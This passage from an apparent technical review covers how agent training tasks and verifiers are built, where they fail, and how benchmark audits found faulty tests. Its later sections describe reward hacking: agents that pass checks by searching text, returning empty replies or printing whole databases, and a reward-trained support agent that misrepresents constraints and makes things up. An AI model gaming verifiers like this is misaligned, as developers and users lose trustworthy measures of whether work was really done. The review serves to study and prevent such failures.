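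1. Find a change. Chen and colleagues collected about 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025. They dropped very large changes, changes without tests and anything that overlapped with known benchmarks, and they favoured changes linked to a bug report. About 1 million remained.
2. Separate the fix from the tests. A language model sorts the edits into two groups, so that the pipeline can apply the tests without the fix.
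3. Rebuild the project. An agent works in a virtual machine, installing whatever the project needs until its code runs.
4. Test both versions. The agent writes a script that must fail on the buggy code and pass on the repaired code. It has one command that applies the fix and another that removes it, so it can try the script on both versions and revise it.
5. Supply the instruction. The linked bug report usually serves.

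The retries in the fourth step raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94% on pull requests held out for testing. But a script can satisfy the fail-then-pass rule without running the project, by searching the source file for the text of the fix. Such a script would reject a correct repair written differently and accept a broken one that contained the expected text. Chen and colleagues therefore have a language model read each script and reject those that only search text.

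The researchers measured how common this shortcut is on 320 pull requests. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a script that told the two versions apart for 85% of them, or 77.8% when text-searching scripts were excluded. A smaller Qwen model that the researchers had trained for the task scored 82.5%, or 78.4% without those scripts. Its success rate was lowest for C and C++ projects, at 57.5%, compared with 85.4% for Python.

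In the full run, 75.9% of builds succeeded, which gave 717,122 tasks. Another 90,571 came from pull requests without a linked bug report, for a total of 807,693 tasks from 52,960 repositories. This total is about 2.4% of the pull requests collected, and the early filters removed most of the rest. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar yield of 1.7%, or about 100,000 tasks from 6 million pull requests.

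The instruction needs care because a user who reports a bug doesn't know which names for new functions or which error messages the hidden tests require. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes adding these requirements to the task so that a reasonable solution can pass. Zhao and colleagues have one agent write the problem description, while two others set up the environment and create tests. For pull requests without a bug report, Chen and colleagues use their titles and descriptions as the instructions. Whoever wrote that text had already made the fix, so it may give away part of the answer.

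The *GLM-5* pipeline keeps more detail about the tests than Chen and colleagues do. A language model writes a small program that reads each project's test output and sorts the tests into fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass groups. The pipeline produced over 10,000 environments in nine programming languages. Chen and colleagues use a single pass-or-fail result from the script, which works in any language but detects damage to previously working functions only if the script tests them.

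The supply of real bug fixes is limited because, as *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) points out, it can't grow faster than people write software and validate tasks. One way around this is to break a project that already runs. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes inserting bugs by rule or by having a model rewrite code, then generating a matching bug report. The team kept a bug only if it made an existing test fail and undoing the change made the test pass again. They also withheld the tests that exposed the bug. This produced about 800,000 tasks, separate from the 807,693 above. *SWE-at-Scale* describes an approach between collecting real fixes and inserting artificial bugs, in which a model learns from past fixes and creates new bugs from them.

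When a builder creates a task by breaking a working program, the program's existing tests can serve as the verifier with little extra work. However, Chen and colleagues argue that artificial bugs don't capture the complexity and rare difficulties of real ones.

### Tasks written from nothing

Many kinds of computer work have no equivalent of the pull request. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (Peng, Zhang et al., 2026) generates command-line tasks without any source material. A language model receives a description of one of ten domains, such as networking or data science, followed by the marker that opens a user's turn, and continues the text by writing a request that a user might make. A model given another prompt rejects requests that are vague, unrealistically large, or dependent on missing hardware or outside accounts.

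The surviving requests are still only text. Five agents then turn each one into a package:

1. The first rewrites the request as a precise instruction. Every input and output file gets a full path, and every output gets an exact format, down to column names and decimal places. The instruction must not hint at the solution.
2. The second creates the input files and the recipe for the container, starting from a fixed Ubuntu image.
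3. The third writes a reference solution as a shell script.
4. The fourth writes the tests.
5. The fifth sets limits on time, processors, memory and storage.

Each agent reads a log of the earlier stages, so the tests are less likely to look for a file the environment never contained. But the agent that writes the tests has already seen the solution, so it may write tests that accept only that solution. Peng and colleagues tell it to check whether each test would pass a lazy student who submitted an empty file or made-up data, and whether it would fail an expert who used a different method. The agent then revises the test accordingly.

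The prompt describes these rounds as "mental iteration", meaning the model imagines the student and the expert instead of running their programs. After each stage, the pipeline checks that the expected files exist and retries if they don't. This check is weaker than the one in *Terminal-Bench-LILT*, where the solution has to pass the tests. *GLM-5* describes a stricter pipeline for tasks based on technical web pages, in which the agent that writes the task must run Harbor's validation script and revise its work until all the automatic checks pass.

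*Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (Jiaxin Zhang, 2026) describes a filter that comes closer to a blind solve. In Endless Terminals, another set of generated command-line tasks, a strong model attempts every task 16 times, and the builders discard the tasks it never solves. This removes roughly half the tasks that had already passed the build stage. Some of the discarded tasks are impossible, but others may just be too hard for that model. The filter also keeps tasks that the model solves only by exploiting a bad test.

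### Copies of websites

Training agents on live websites is awkward because the agents may disturb other users or be blocked as automated traffic, and developers cannot reset the site after each attempt if they don't own it. A copy of the site avoids these problems and also lets its builder inspect the database behind the pages.

In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) had GPT-5.2 copy 149 websites from screenshots. For each site, the model wrote the pages, the program behind them, a database and a small Python library for querying the data. It then used the site through an automated browser and fixed the faults it found. The process took an average of 84 minutes per site, including generating about 50 tasks, and produced 7,400 tasks in total.

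In one task on a copied apartment site, the agent must sort the listings in Columbus, Ohio, by price and give the name and rent of the cheapest. A short program makes the same query through the Python library. If the program runs, the task is possible. The verifier uses the program's result as the expected answer, so no model has to judge the agent's reply.

The same idea works without web pages. For customer-service tasks, builders often treat every tool as an operation on a database. After a simulated customer returns an item, the verifier compares the final database with the one a correct refund would have produced. Jiaxin Zhang calls this approach the workhorse for tool-using agents. In one such project, Agent World Model, more than 85% of environments built successfully on the first try. A successful build means the software starts, but it may still not behave like a real shop.

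Cheaply made copies of websites have a poor reputation. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", and that this is why there are so many bad environments. Vibe coding a site means having AI generate it with little checking. A fault in a cloned application can also affect hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often holds only one.

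Measurements by Chae and colleagues give the complaint some support, even though they tested and repaired their copies. Four graduate students examined a sample of 30 instances, two students to each. Navigation and forms always worked, but search worked only 81% of the time. The students judged 90% of tasks feasible and found the automatic verifier correct in 76% of cases. The sample is small, but a verifier that is wrong about a quarter of the time would be a serious problem in training. The most common cause of the verifier's errors was that resetting the database filled it with different random data, so the stored answer no longer matched. Chae and colleagues found that rerunning the short query programs reliably exposes and corrects these errors.

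Another remedy is to use the real software instead of a copy. *SaaS-Bench* uses deployed business applications, and its reviewers check that every item and operation a task mentions exists in the running software. AI companies also work with the firms that own the software. Barber and Denain mention Anthropic's partnership with Benchling, which makes laboratory software, and OpenAI's partnership with the payment company Stripe. They don't know the details but think it likely that the partners often help create environments or tasks.

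### Office work with real files

For office work, the files can matter more than the application. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026), from researchers at Tencent and Fudan University, describes a pipeline called WorkForge that starts with an expert's account of a workflow, such as a teacher's description of how to mark a test, group the errors and prepare explanations. An agent searches the web for suitable real files and puts them in a folder. The pipeline then extracts facts from the files, such as the values in a spreadsheet, and bases both the task and its scoring on those facts.

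This order is meant to prevent a particular error. A model that writes the task first may ask for a figure that none of the files contains, or score the agent against a requirement it invented. If *W* is the folder of files, *q* the instruction, *h* the solution plan, *F* the verified facts and *V* the scoring criteria, then the package is roughly

*T* = ((*W*, *q*), (*h*, *F*, *V*)),

where the agent sees only the first pair. Programs check exact values, and a language model scores qualities such as the clarity of an explanation. WorkForge produced 16,665 tasks in 40 professional fields, with an average of 42 files and 22 scoring criteria per task.

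### Environments simulated by a model

A neural network can also simulate the software, generating a plausible result instead of actually running a command or looking up an order. The builder then doesn't have to install anything and can include services for which only the documentation is public. Li and colleagues divide such simulators by what they predict. Some generate the next image, which preserves visual detail but includes much that is irrelevant. Others generate text, which is compact but loses information. A third group predicts an internal numerical representation, which is hard for people to interpret.

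*ASTRA* (2026), from Beike Language and Intelligence, gathered documentation for 19,036 tools from 1,585 tool servers. The agent called the real tool if its server was running. If only the documentation was available, a language model made up a plausible response, using a record of the session to stay consistent with earlier ones. The simulation deliberately made 20% of its calls fail, to imitate timeouts and unreachable services.

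When a model simulates a tool, its responses can be plausible but false. For example, a simulated booking tool might confirm a seat on a flight that an earlier response had described as full. An agent that acts on the confirmation is behaving sensibly, even though the environment is inconsistent. The simulator also stores no booking for a verifier to inspect, so another model has to judge the conversation. Reinforcement learning on such judgements could teach the agent to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

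*ASTRA* uses simulated responses only to produce example solutions for imitation. For reinforcement learning, it builds environments from executable code. A model breaks a question into smaller questions with known answers, and the pipeline turns the steps that need a tool into programs. Rules can then check whether the agent has obtained each intermediate answer. *ASTRA* argues that long tasks need such environments because training over many turns depends on consistent responses and reliable rewards.

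### What training on these tasks gains

The projects report large improvements, but their baselines differ:

| Source of tasks | Model before training | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, code changes | Qwen3-Next-80A3 | SWE-bench Verified | 50.3% | over 61% |
| Chen and colleagues, code changes | Qwen3-30B-A3B | SWE-bench Multilingual | about 32% | 42.0% (peak) |
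| Peng and colleagues, from nothing | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 4.5% | 18.5% |
| Chae and colleagues, copied websites | Qwen3-4B | WebArena-Lite | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| WorkForge, real files | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | GDPval (professional work) | 45.5 | 73.6 |
| WorkForge, real files | Qwen3.5-27B | GDPval | 79.4 | 82.4 |

The two WorkForge rows show how much the starting model matters. The model that gained 28 points was a base model, without the usual training in following instructions and using tools. The other model, which already had that training, gained 3 points. So some of the larger gain probably comes from basic skills that many other collections could have taught.

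Several of the models also learned by imitating stronger ones. For the result in the first row, Chen and colleagues trained on 500,000 successful attempts by a much larger Qwen model. Zhao and colleagues likewise fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on 71,498 example solutions, and it reached 64% on SWE-bench Verified, nearly three times its earlier score. Such gains reflect both the value of the tasks and the ability of the model that solved them.

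An experiment tests the packages more directly when the verifiers supply the training signal, as in the second row, where the model learned from its own attempts and the scripts decided which had succeeded. Peng and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model and 602 environments. They trained the model to prefer the better of two attempts at each task, as scored by the generated tests. The model's score rose from 4.8% to 6.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 but fell from 14.7% to 14.4% on the first version of the benchmark. Both changes are within the margins of error the paper reports for the starting scores, so this is weak evidence that the tests are good.

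Chae and colleagues compared training on the copied websites with training on two existing collections of web tasks. The same small Qwen model gained 6.1 points when trained on the copied websites, but lost 4.2 points when trained on one collection and 1.8 when trained on the other. So the improvement didn't come simply from more practice with web pages.

All of this assumes that the training tasks don't resemble the test tasks too closely. Peng and colleagues removed any task that shared 13 consecutive words or word fragments with Terminal-Bench, but a reworded version of the same problem would pass that filter. Jiaxin Zhang notes that builders rarely measure how similar tasks are in meaning.

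### Correctness, diversity, difficulty and fidelity

Li and colleagues divide environment quality into these four categories and conclude that only correctness has well-established methods of evaluation. Builders routinely check that an environment starts, that a solution exists and that the verifier accepts it. These checks are easy to automate, so Chen and colleagues could apply them to a million candidates. They are less useful for showing whether the verifier judges other solutions fairly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks still include ambiguous instructions, unsuitable environments and tests that don't match the description. They built an AI judge to find such tasks, but it agreed with human labels only 79% of the time. By the judge's estimate, the collection is about as good as SWE-rebench, and it is 38 times as large.

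Builders often report diversity as a count of domains, tools or file types. Peng and colleagues counted more than 720 different Linux commands in their example solutions. Other builders remove tasks whose descriptions are too similar. Neither method shows whether the variety helps. Peng and colleagues tested this by leaving out one domain at a time and retraining a small model. The average score fell in every case, by between 0.3 and 2.5 points. But on Terminal-Bench 2.0, leaving out system administration raised the score from 4.8% to 7.9%, which suggests that much of the variation was noise. Adding environments also helps less as their number grows. In one project that Jiaxin Zhang reviews, average scores roughly doubled with the first few hundred environments and then levelled off.

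The number of steps, tools or files a task involves is a simple proxy for its difficulty, but pass rates are more informative because a long task can still be easy. Pass rates depend on the model attempting the task, so builders have to match the difficulty of training tasks to the model being trained. Human performance is a steadier reference point but costs more to collect.

Fidelity to real work is the hardest to measure, because a task can run perfectly without resembling anything people do at work. *SaaS-Bench* asks experts whether each task reflects a genuine workflow. *WorkForge* compared folders of real files with model-generated folders for the same workflows. The real folders held 5.4 times as many files and 2.4 times as many file types, and the relevant information was spread across more files. An agent trained only on the generated folders would get little practice at searching.

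Developers evaluate some qualities of simulated environments more often than others. Li and colleagues list 19 simulators that generate text or code. The developers evaluated all 19 for correctness, but only eight for fidelity and three for diversity. For simulators that generate images, 23 of the 24 evaluations covered fidelity, perhaps because standard measures exist for comparing generated video with real footage. No equally standard measure exists for how closely an invented error message or database reply resembles the real one.

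Researchers can indirectly test the fidelity of generated tasks by measuring how well models trained on them do on tasks that people wrote independently. Jiaxin Zhang reports that models trained on Endless Terminals improved strongly on other tasks from the same generator, but their scores on the human-written Terminal-Bench 2.0 stayed low unless they had first learned from example solutions.

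## Verifiers and rewards

Training and evaluation both treat the verifier's verdict as the truth about an attempt, even though a verifier may be too strict or too lenient. The common kinds of verifier differ in what they look at, what they cost and how they tend to fail:

| Verifier | Input | Procedure | Cost | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | The program the agent leaves behind | Run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones | Computing time for every attempt | Rejects a correct program written differently, or misses a bug that no test covers |
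| State check | The final database or files | Compare them with a stored correct state or a list of conditions | Very low once someone has written the check | Accepts an attempt that did little or nothing |
| Answer matching | The agent's final answer | Compare the text or number with a key | Almost nothing | Rejects a right answer in an unexpected format |
| Model with a rubric | The output, and often the record of the attempt | A language model answers each question in the rubric | One or more model calls | Gives different verdicts on the same work |
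| Human judgement | Anything a person can read or run | Experts grade the work, often several per item | High, and slow | Experts disagree with one another |

Anthropic recommends grading with programs wherever they can do the job, with models where a program is too rigid, and with people mainly to check the other graders. It also recommends grading the result instead of the exact sequence of steps, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't foresee.

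### Tests

SWE-bench takes its fail-to-pass tests from the pull request that fixed the bug, so the tests were written to confirm one particular fix. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, a Python library for building websites. A date-selection form crashed when a request contained an enormous year, and the bug report said only that it shouldn't crash. The hidden test passes only if the repaired function returns exactly the text "0-0-0". Another reasonable fix, which returns whatever the user typed, as the form already does with other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

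Tests can also be too weak, because they cover only the inputs that someone thought to include. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined KernelBench, where agents write fast routines for graphics processors. The verifier ran each routine on arrays of random numbers and compared the output with that of a correct program. The size and memory layout of the arrays never changed, so routines that would fail on other sizes or layouts still passed. This overstated the share of correct routines by about 31 percentage points.

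### Checks on the final state

State checks work well when the agent is supposed to change something, for example by issuing a refund, but badly when the right result is no change. In τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, 38% of the airline tasks are requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. For these tasks the verifier checks that the database is unchanged, so an agent that returns empty replies scores 38%. Zhu and colleagues note that this is higher than the score of an agent built on GPT-4o.

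In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the verifier of the successor, τ²-bench, on attempts they knew to be right or wrong. They made "near-misses" by removing one step from the reference solution or slightly changing one value. The verifier judged every such attempt correctly on 89 of 146 tasks. On another 33 tasks it accepted at least one near-miss, and it caught 53% of them on average. On the remaining 24 the reference solution changes nothing in the database, and on 23 of these an agent that did nothing got full marks.

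A state check can also look for the wrong evidence. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) describes a check that searched the database's log for a certain command and gave credit even if the command never ran. The check now requires the agent to retrieve a specific piece of data. The change affected nine tasks and lowered agents' success rates by up to 32.5 percentage points.

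Strict state checks also reject good work, because a task may have more acceptable end states than its author listed. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in τ²-bench's airline policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, and the verifier marked it as a failure. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, some checks locate items by their position in the code of live web pages. When the sites changed, 13 of the 46 browser tasks broke. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points.

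### Matching an answer

The simplest kind of matching requires the agent's answer to equal the key exactly. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the grader rejected "96.12" because the key was "96.124991…". Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other faults, including ambiguous instructions and a restrictive harness, so strict matching explains only part of the increase.

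A looser method accepts any reply that contains the right answer. It tolerates extra words, but it can accept an answer with "not" in front of it, and it rewards an agent that lists every possibility. A few τ-bench tasks use text from the database as the expected answer, so an agent that prints the whole database passes them. If the instruction states the required format, the match can be strict without being unfair.

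### Model judges and human graders

A model judge grades the agent's work against a rubric, a list of criteria. Anthropic suggests judging each criterion in a separate call and letting the model answer "Unknown" when it lacks evidence. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a benchmark of coding, web, office and security work, combines model judges with programs. For an office task, rules check files and values, while a model answers yes-or-no questions about evidence that the benchmark extracts after the agent stops. For a web page, another agent may operate the finished page to test it. The benchmark publishes no overall average because the four kinds of work use different verifiers.

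Model judges can give inconsistent verdicts. MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, uses one model judge for all its tasks. Zhang and colleagues examined 500 of these tasks and found 72 on which the judge changed its verdict when given identical input again. On 47 tasks, it rejected a correct answer that they had only reworded.

Human grading is too slow for most training. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, at least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. Reviewing every rollout this way would take too long in a training run with 25,000 rollouts per step. Instead, people can grade a sample, and developers can check the automatic verifier against those grades.

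To measure how good model-written verifiers are, Zhang and colleagues had GLM-5.2 write one for each task, given the task and its starting environment but no reference solution. They compared the verifiers' verdicts with the official ones using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With their own harness, κ was 0.79 on τ²-bench and 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, but only 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, counting missing verdicts as errors. The Terminal-Bench verifiers accepted just 45% of the reference solutions. With seven other harnesses around the same model, κ on τ²-bench ranged from 0.16 to 0.73, so a generated verifier's quality depends heavily on the software around the model that writes it.

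### From verdict to reward

The simplest reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), in which agents keep extending their own code, uses this for each step, and most of its verifiers also retest features from earlier steps. That discourages an agent from breaking old features to add new ones. When the step is to make a library faster, the reward is

*r* = *c* × *v*,

where *c* is 1 if the outputs are correct and *v* is 1 if the speed-up exceeds that of a reference solution. Fast but wrong code earns nothing. Beating the reference by a wide margin earns no more than beating it narrowly, so the agent has no reason to go further.

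Pass-or-fail rewards give a nearly finished attempt the same score as an empty one. Anthropic therefore recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer, but fails to issue the refund, has done better than one that fails immediately. However, with partial credit the agent may learn to collect only the easy points. If a rubric has ten equally weighted items and the refund is one of them, an agent can earn 0.9 without issuing the refund. Making the refund compulsory, or giving it most of the weight, removes that incentive.

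Some developers also reward intermediate steps. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that training on long tasks can stall or collapse when rewards are sparse and hard to verify. A process reward model estimates how promising the attempt is at each step. One way to estimate this is to continue the task several times from the same point and count the successes. If six of eight continuations succeed from just before an edit, but only two of eight succeed from just after it, the edit was probably a mistake. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) calls this method impractical for long tasks because each estimate requires many more rollouts. A trained model can make the estimate with less computation, but its predictions can become unreliable when the agent or the harness changes.

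Penalties for length or cost encourage shorter attempts and sometimes discourage careful ones. Under the 40-turn penalty that Golubev and colleagues used, five extra turns of testing after the tenth turn lower the reward by about 0.17 of a point, so they are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct patch by more than 17 percentage points.

*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate reward for customer-service agents at Uber. With a reward based only on the outcome, about 40% of the rewarded attempts misrepresented a constraint, and the agent made things up in about 3.8% of attempts. The new reward also checks the agent's factual claims against what its tools returned, and compares the number of records before and after to catch unnecessary ones. It subtracts points for repeated identical calls, errors and unnecessary steps. The paper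 doesn't test these terms separately, so its results don't show which ones help.

### The arithmetic of verifier error

Let *p* be the agent's true success rate. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct attempts that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. Then

measured rate = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR.

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions (TPR = 0.95) and 10% of incorrect ones (FPR = 0.10). An agent that solves 60% of tasks scores 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 61%, and one that solves 70% scores 69.5%. The 10-point gap shrinks to 8.5 because the verifier multiplies every true difference by TPR − FPR, which is 0.85 here. Neither score would look wrong by itself, since the two kinds of error roughly cancel at these success rates and leave each score within a point of the true rate. An agent that never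 succeeded would score 10%, and a perfect one 95%.

If the error rates are known, the formula can be turned around:

*p* = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to model judges, estimating both rates from a sample with trusted labels. But dividing by TPR − FPR also magnifies random error. In an example from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so a model that is always wrong would score 30%. Correcting the scores in this example would widen their margins of error by at least two-thirds.

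So far, both agents have faced the same error rates. If the rates differ, the ranking can reverse:

| Error rates | Agent A (true rate 60%) | Agent B (true rate 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| TPR 0.95 and FPR 0.10 for both | 61% | 69.5% |
| FPR rises to 0.35 for A | 71% | 69.5% |
| TPR falls to 0.80 for B | 61% | 59% |

In the second row, A's failures look more convincing than B's. In the third, B solves tasks correctly but in ways the tests don't allow for. Correcting both scores with the same pair of rates doesn't help, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that doing so can leave the worse model ranked higher.

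Memory is one reason the rates may differ. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its auditors considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement didn't explicitly call for. The model's written reasoning showed it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. An agent without that memory could write an equally good fix and fail.

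Verifiers can have high error rates in practice. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports an audit by Datacurve, the company behind the DeepSWE benchmark. Datacurve ran ten model configurations on 30 random tasks from each of two benchmarks and had a model judge whether each patch solved the problem. The verifiers in SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench with longer tasks, accepted 8.5% of wrong patches and rejected 24% of correct ones. The rates for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%.

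If SWE-Bench Pro's rates applied to every agent, a perfect agent would score 76%. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports a score of 80.3% for the best models. Either the rates are wrong for the benchmark as a whole, which is possible with 30 tasks and a fallible judge, or the best models meet the tests' unstated requirements more often than the models Datacurve tested.

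Datacurve's interest in the result is not the only reason for some caution about DeepSWE's low rates. Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's verifiers are written by hand to check observable behaviour, which should make them fairer to unusual solutions. However, on 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks, Zhang and colleagues could remove one block of changes from the reference solution and still get full marks. Real agents may seldom leave out such a block, so the low rates could still be accurate.

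### What the audits found

Zhu and colleagues built their Agentic Benchmark Checklist from 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. Its three parts cover tasks (whether an agent can succeed only by having the ability under test), verifiers (whether a pass means the agent completed the task) and reporting (how openly developers disclose a benchmark's weaknesses). When they applied it to ten benchmarks, they found faulty verifiers in seven, faulty tasks in seven and gaps in reporting in all ten.

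Most of the measured verifier faults accepted incorrect work, as in τ-bench and KernelBench. WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, overstated scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points, partly because its model judge accepted an empty reply when the right answer was "N/A". The main exception was OSWorld, whose broken checks rejected correct work.

OpenAI's 2026 review of SWE-bench Verified found the opposite problem, tests that rejected correct work. Of the 138 audited problems, 35.5% had tests that required one particular implementation. For one repair to Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem statement never mentions, so many valid solutions fail before any test runs. Another 18.8% had tests for features outside the problem description. In one of these, the original pull request fixed three bugs and the tests cover all three, but the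 description given to the agent mentions only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

The two audits reached different results largely because they used different methods. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model often failed, which tends to turn up strict tests. A test that accepts almost anything rarely causes failures, so it would seldom appear in such a sample. Zhu and colleagues looked for ways to pass without doing the work, which tends to turn up weak tests. Zhang and colleagues did the same and also mostly found leniency.

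OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro found some tests too strict and others too weak. An automated filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. Strict tests and missing requirements were common, but for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks the engineers most often chose weak tests as the main fault, compared with 4.1% for the agents. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and no longer recommends the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

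Aggarwal and Hu looked for strict tests in SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-Bench Pro without starting from failures. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's description and tests and judged whether the tests would reject some reasonable, correct fix. Both models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. The top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of its flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

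Flagged tasks might just be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests for those tasks, changing only requirements that the task description left open. When they regraded 2,186 failed patches from the same submissions, about 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they also forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% passed. When the model was free to decline, it changed none of those tests.

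If every newly passing patch were correct, each submission would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, and 28 of the 30 would change rank. These are upper limits, since a loosened test can accept a wrong patch. But the spread suggests that the original tests penalise some agents more than others, which can reverse rankings. Strengthening the tests also changes rankings. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, which added tests to catch plausible but wrong patches. These tests rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 submissions, and all 30 changed rank.

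### Work that no test settles

Two patches can pass the same tests even though one copies the same code into five places and will be hard to maintain. A report can contain only true statements and still omit what the reader needed. Developers have to rely on people, or on models with rubrics, to judge such work.

Breaking a question about quality into parts makes some of it checkable. For a research report, Anthropic suggests asking whether the sources support each claim, whether the report covers a list of key facts and whether the sources are authoritative. Experts may still disagree on other parts, such as whether the report is comprehensive. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole, which OpenAI describes as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

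The evidence that model judges agree with people is fairly encouraging for narrow questions. Aggarwal and Hu tested two model judges on tasks held out from the design of their prompt, flagging a task only if both models did. The two together flagged 89% of the tasks that human reviewers had found too strict and 4% of those known to be fine. Claude Opus 5.5 alone did as well as the pair, but GPT-6.1 Sol alone flagged 18% of the fine tasks. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of points from reviews of scientific papers were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones.

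Agreement is lower when the question requires more judgement. SPICE, another tool that Aggarwal and Hu discuss, uses a model to imitate the human ratings behind SWE-bench Verified. On 110 tasks, it agreed with the majority of annotators 87.3% of the time on whether the bug report was clear, but only 68.5% on whether the tests were suitable. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the human reviewers' labels overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases.

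Tests of judges can also make them look more reliable than they are, because researchers tend to choose examples with clear answers. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges agreed with each other at a κ of 0.82 on such examples, but at only 0.61 across all of SWE-bench Verified, which includes borderline cases. None of these studies tested whether a model and an expert would agree that a program is well designed or a report is useful. Those judgements are probably harder than deciding whether two comments are similar, so the high figures shouldn't be assumed to apply to them.

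The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses rubrics for web design, user feedback for everyday agent work and a separate agent to check long tasks. It argues that no fixed reward stays effective as the model improves, partly because a stronger model may find ways to satisfy the verifier without doing the task. A judge that matched experts on last year's agents may therefore have different error rates on this year's, and developers need new expert grades to check.

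## Agents that score without doing the task

A verifier's error rates can change during training because training changes the kinds of attempts the model makes. If a few attempts earn a reward without doing the task, the model learns to produce more like them. This is called reward hacking, and a verifier that looked accurate on the model's early attempts may do little to prevent it.

### Why training finds the faults

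A simplified calculation shows how quickly a rare shortcut can take over. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut in a share *x* of its attempts and works honestly in the rest. The verifier accepts a share *a* of the shortcuts and a share *b* of the honest attempts. Developers keep the accepted attempts and train the model until its new attempts have the same mix. The accepted shortcuts make up *ax* of all attempts and the accepted honest work makes up *b*(1 − *x*), so the new share of shortcuts, *x′*, satisfies

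*x′* / (1 − *x′*) = (*a* / *b*) × *x* / (1 − *x*).

Let the agent solve 20% of the tasks it attempts honestly, and let the verifier judge honest work perfectly but accept every shortcut. Then *a* / *b* is 5, and the odds of a shortcut grow fivefold in each round. If the agent starts with one shortcut in a hundred attempts, the numbers develop like this:

| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the shortcut | Measured pass rate | Tasks really solved | Wrong attempts accepted |
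|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 5% | 24% | 19% | 6% |
| 2 | 20% | 36% | 16% | 24% |
| 3 | 56% | 65% | 9% | 61% |
| 4 | 86% | 89% | 3% | 89% |

The score more than quadruples while the agent gets worse at the task. The last column shows the false-positive rate. An audit before training would have put it at about 1%, but it rises as the agent increasingly makes the one kind of wrong attempt that the verifier accepts.

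In real training the agent also gets better at honest work, which raises *b* and slows the spread of the shortcut. The odds that the agent takes the shortcut grow by a quarter per round if it solves 80% of the tasks honestly, but fiftyfold if it solves 2%. Shortcuts therefore spread fastest on tasks that the agent can barely do, and developers keep adding such tasks because the agent has little left to learn from easy ones. An agent can't learn a shortcut from rewards if it never tries it, but a stronger model is likely to try more things.

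### Mistakes, learned shortcuts and improvised ones

An agent can make an honest mistake and still pass. It tries to repair a bug, gets it wrong, and no test covers the error. This is an ordinary grading error, and better tests fix it. The agent wasn't looking for a gap in the tests, so the pass is no reason to worry about what it will do on other tasks.

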